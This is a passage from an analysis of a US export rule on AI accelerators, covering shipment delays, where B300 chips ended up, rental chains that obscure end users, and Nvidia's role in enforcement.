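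There is better evidence that the export rule causes delays. Shipments to several countries have stopped, and compliance reviews take about two months. The waits for new B300s are weaker evidence, because some resellers had quoted waits of up to a year before the rule existed.

Delays reduce the computing power available in the meantime, even if every chip eventually finds a user. If shipments halted worldwide for eight weeks and Nvidia then delivered the backlog at once, about 1.1 million accelerators would arrive an average of four weeks late. The lost computing time would be roughly 740 million GPU-hours, enough for two training runs of 10^27 FLOP. If the halt covered only a tenth of shipments, the loss would be a tenth as large.

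Some sellers could offer thousands of B300s while customers elsewhere waited half a year for the same chip because the spare chips were in the wrong place. They were in Asia or on their way there, in servers ordered for particular buildings. A large American buyer usually wants a connected cluster with a warranty and a clear record of ownership, and may prefer to wait for Nvidia. A buyer who needs only computing time can more easily use the chips in Asia. Chips in Singapore respond more slowly to users in New York, but the delay matters little for training or for agents that work for hours.

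The exemption for American companies may speed up the reallocation. A Malaysian data centre now needs a licence for new chips, but a company with US headquarters does not if the required reports are filed. An American hyperscaler could lease a hall that a local company can no longer fill and install its own chips there. A local company that already has chips can rent them to American customers without a new licence. In both cases the building and its electricity stay in use.

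By 5 December, delay and misplacement explained more of the rule's effects than lost demand did. But the rule had been in force for only 16 days, and data centres could keep serving existing Chinese customers until mid-February. Much of the estimated gigawatt may not have reached the market yet, so steady prices in early December are weak evidence about prices in March.

### Control through a few suppliers

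BIS could have such quick effects because few companies make and sell accelerators. Nvidia could cut off four countries by sending instructions to a handful of server makers, whereas Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects to inspect. BIS is also threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to help enforce the rules. Malaysia has told all 117 projects to comply.

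Control over new chips matters more when computing power grows quickly. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and old chips stay in use, chips sold in the past year supply about 62 percent of the total, and those sold in the past two years supply 85 percent. A government that decided who got new chips would soon decide who had most of the world's computing power, even without controlling existing chips. It would not control the chips China makes for itself, and grey-market prices give Chinese manufacturers a strong incentive to make more.

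Scarcity makes the penalty for breaking the rule more serious. A data centre that keeps Chinese tenants without a licence may lose access to future chips, which it can't easily replace in a shortage but could buy from a reseller in a glut. But scarcity also raises the reward for cheating. At a markup of $370,000 per chip, diverting 72 chips would bring in more than $25 million before the smuggler's costs.

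Controlling exports through Nvidia also makes the company a kind of regulator. It chose the 51 percent requirement and decides which orders to review and how quickly. Those decisions can cut off a lawful customer without a hearing. Nvidia also has its own commercial interests in China, and Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

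Rental weakens control because the owner of a chip is often not its user. The Norwegian cluster would count as British in ownership statistics, although a Singapore company rented it for its Chinese parent. The chain from owner to user is even longer if the user rents through a hyperscaler or a broker. BIS now expects data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Some data centres have little incentive to look closely. Nscale, for example, would have had to investigate the customer that provided nearly three-quarters of its revenue.

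Nvidia is making location checks mandatory for cloud providers outside the United States, according to TechPowerUp. Such a check might have revealed the GB300 rack in Shanghai, which was supposed to be in Malaysia. It would not have flagged the chips in Norway, which were in the right building but were used by a company in another country.
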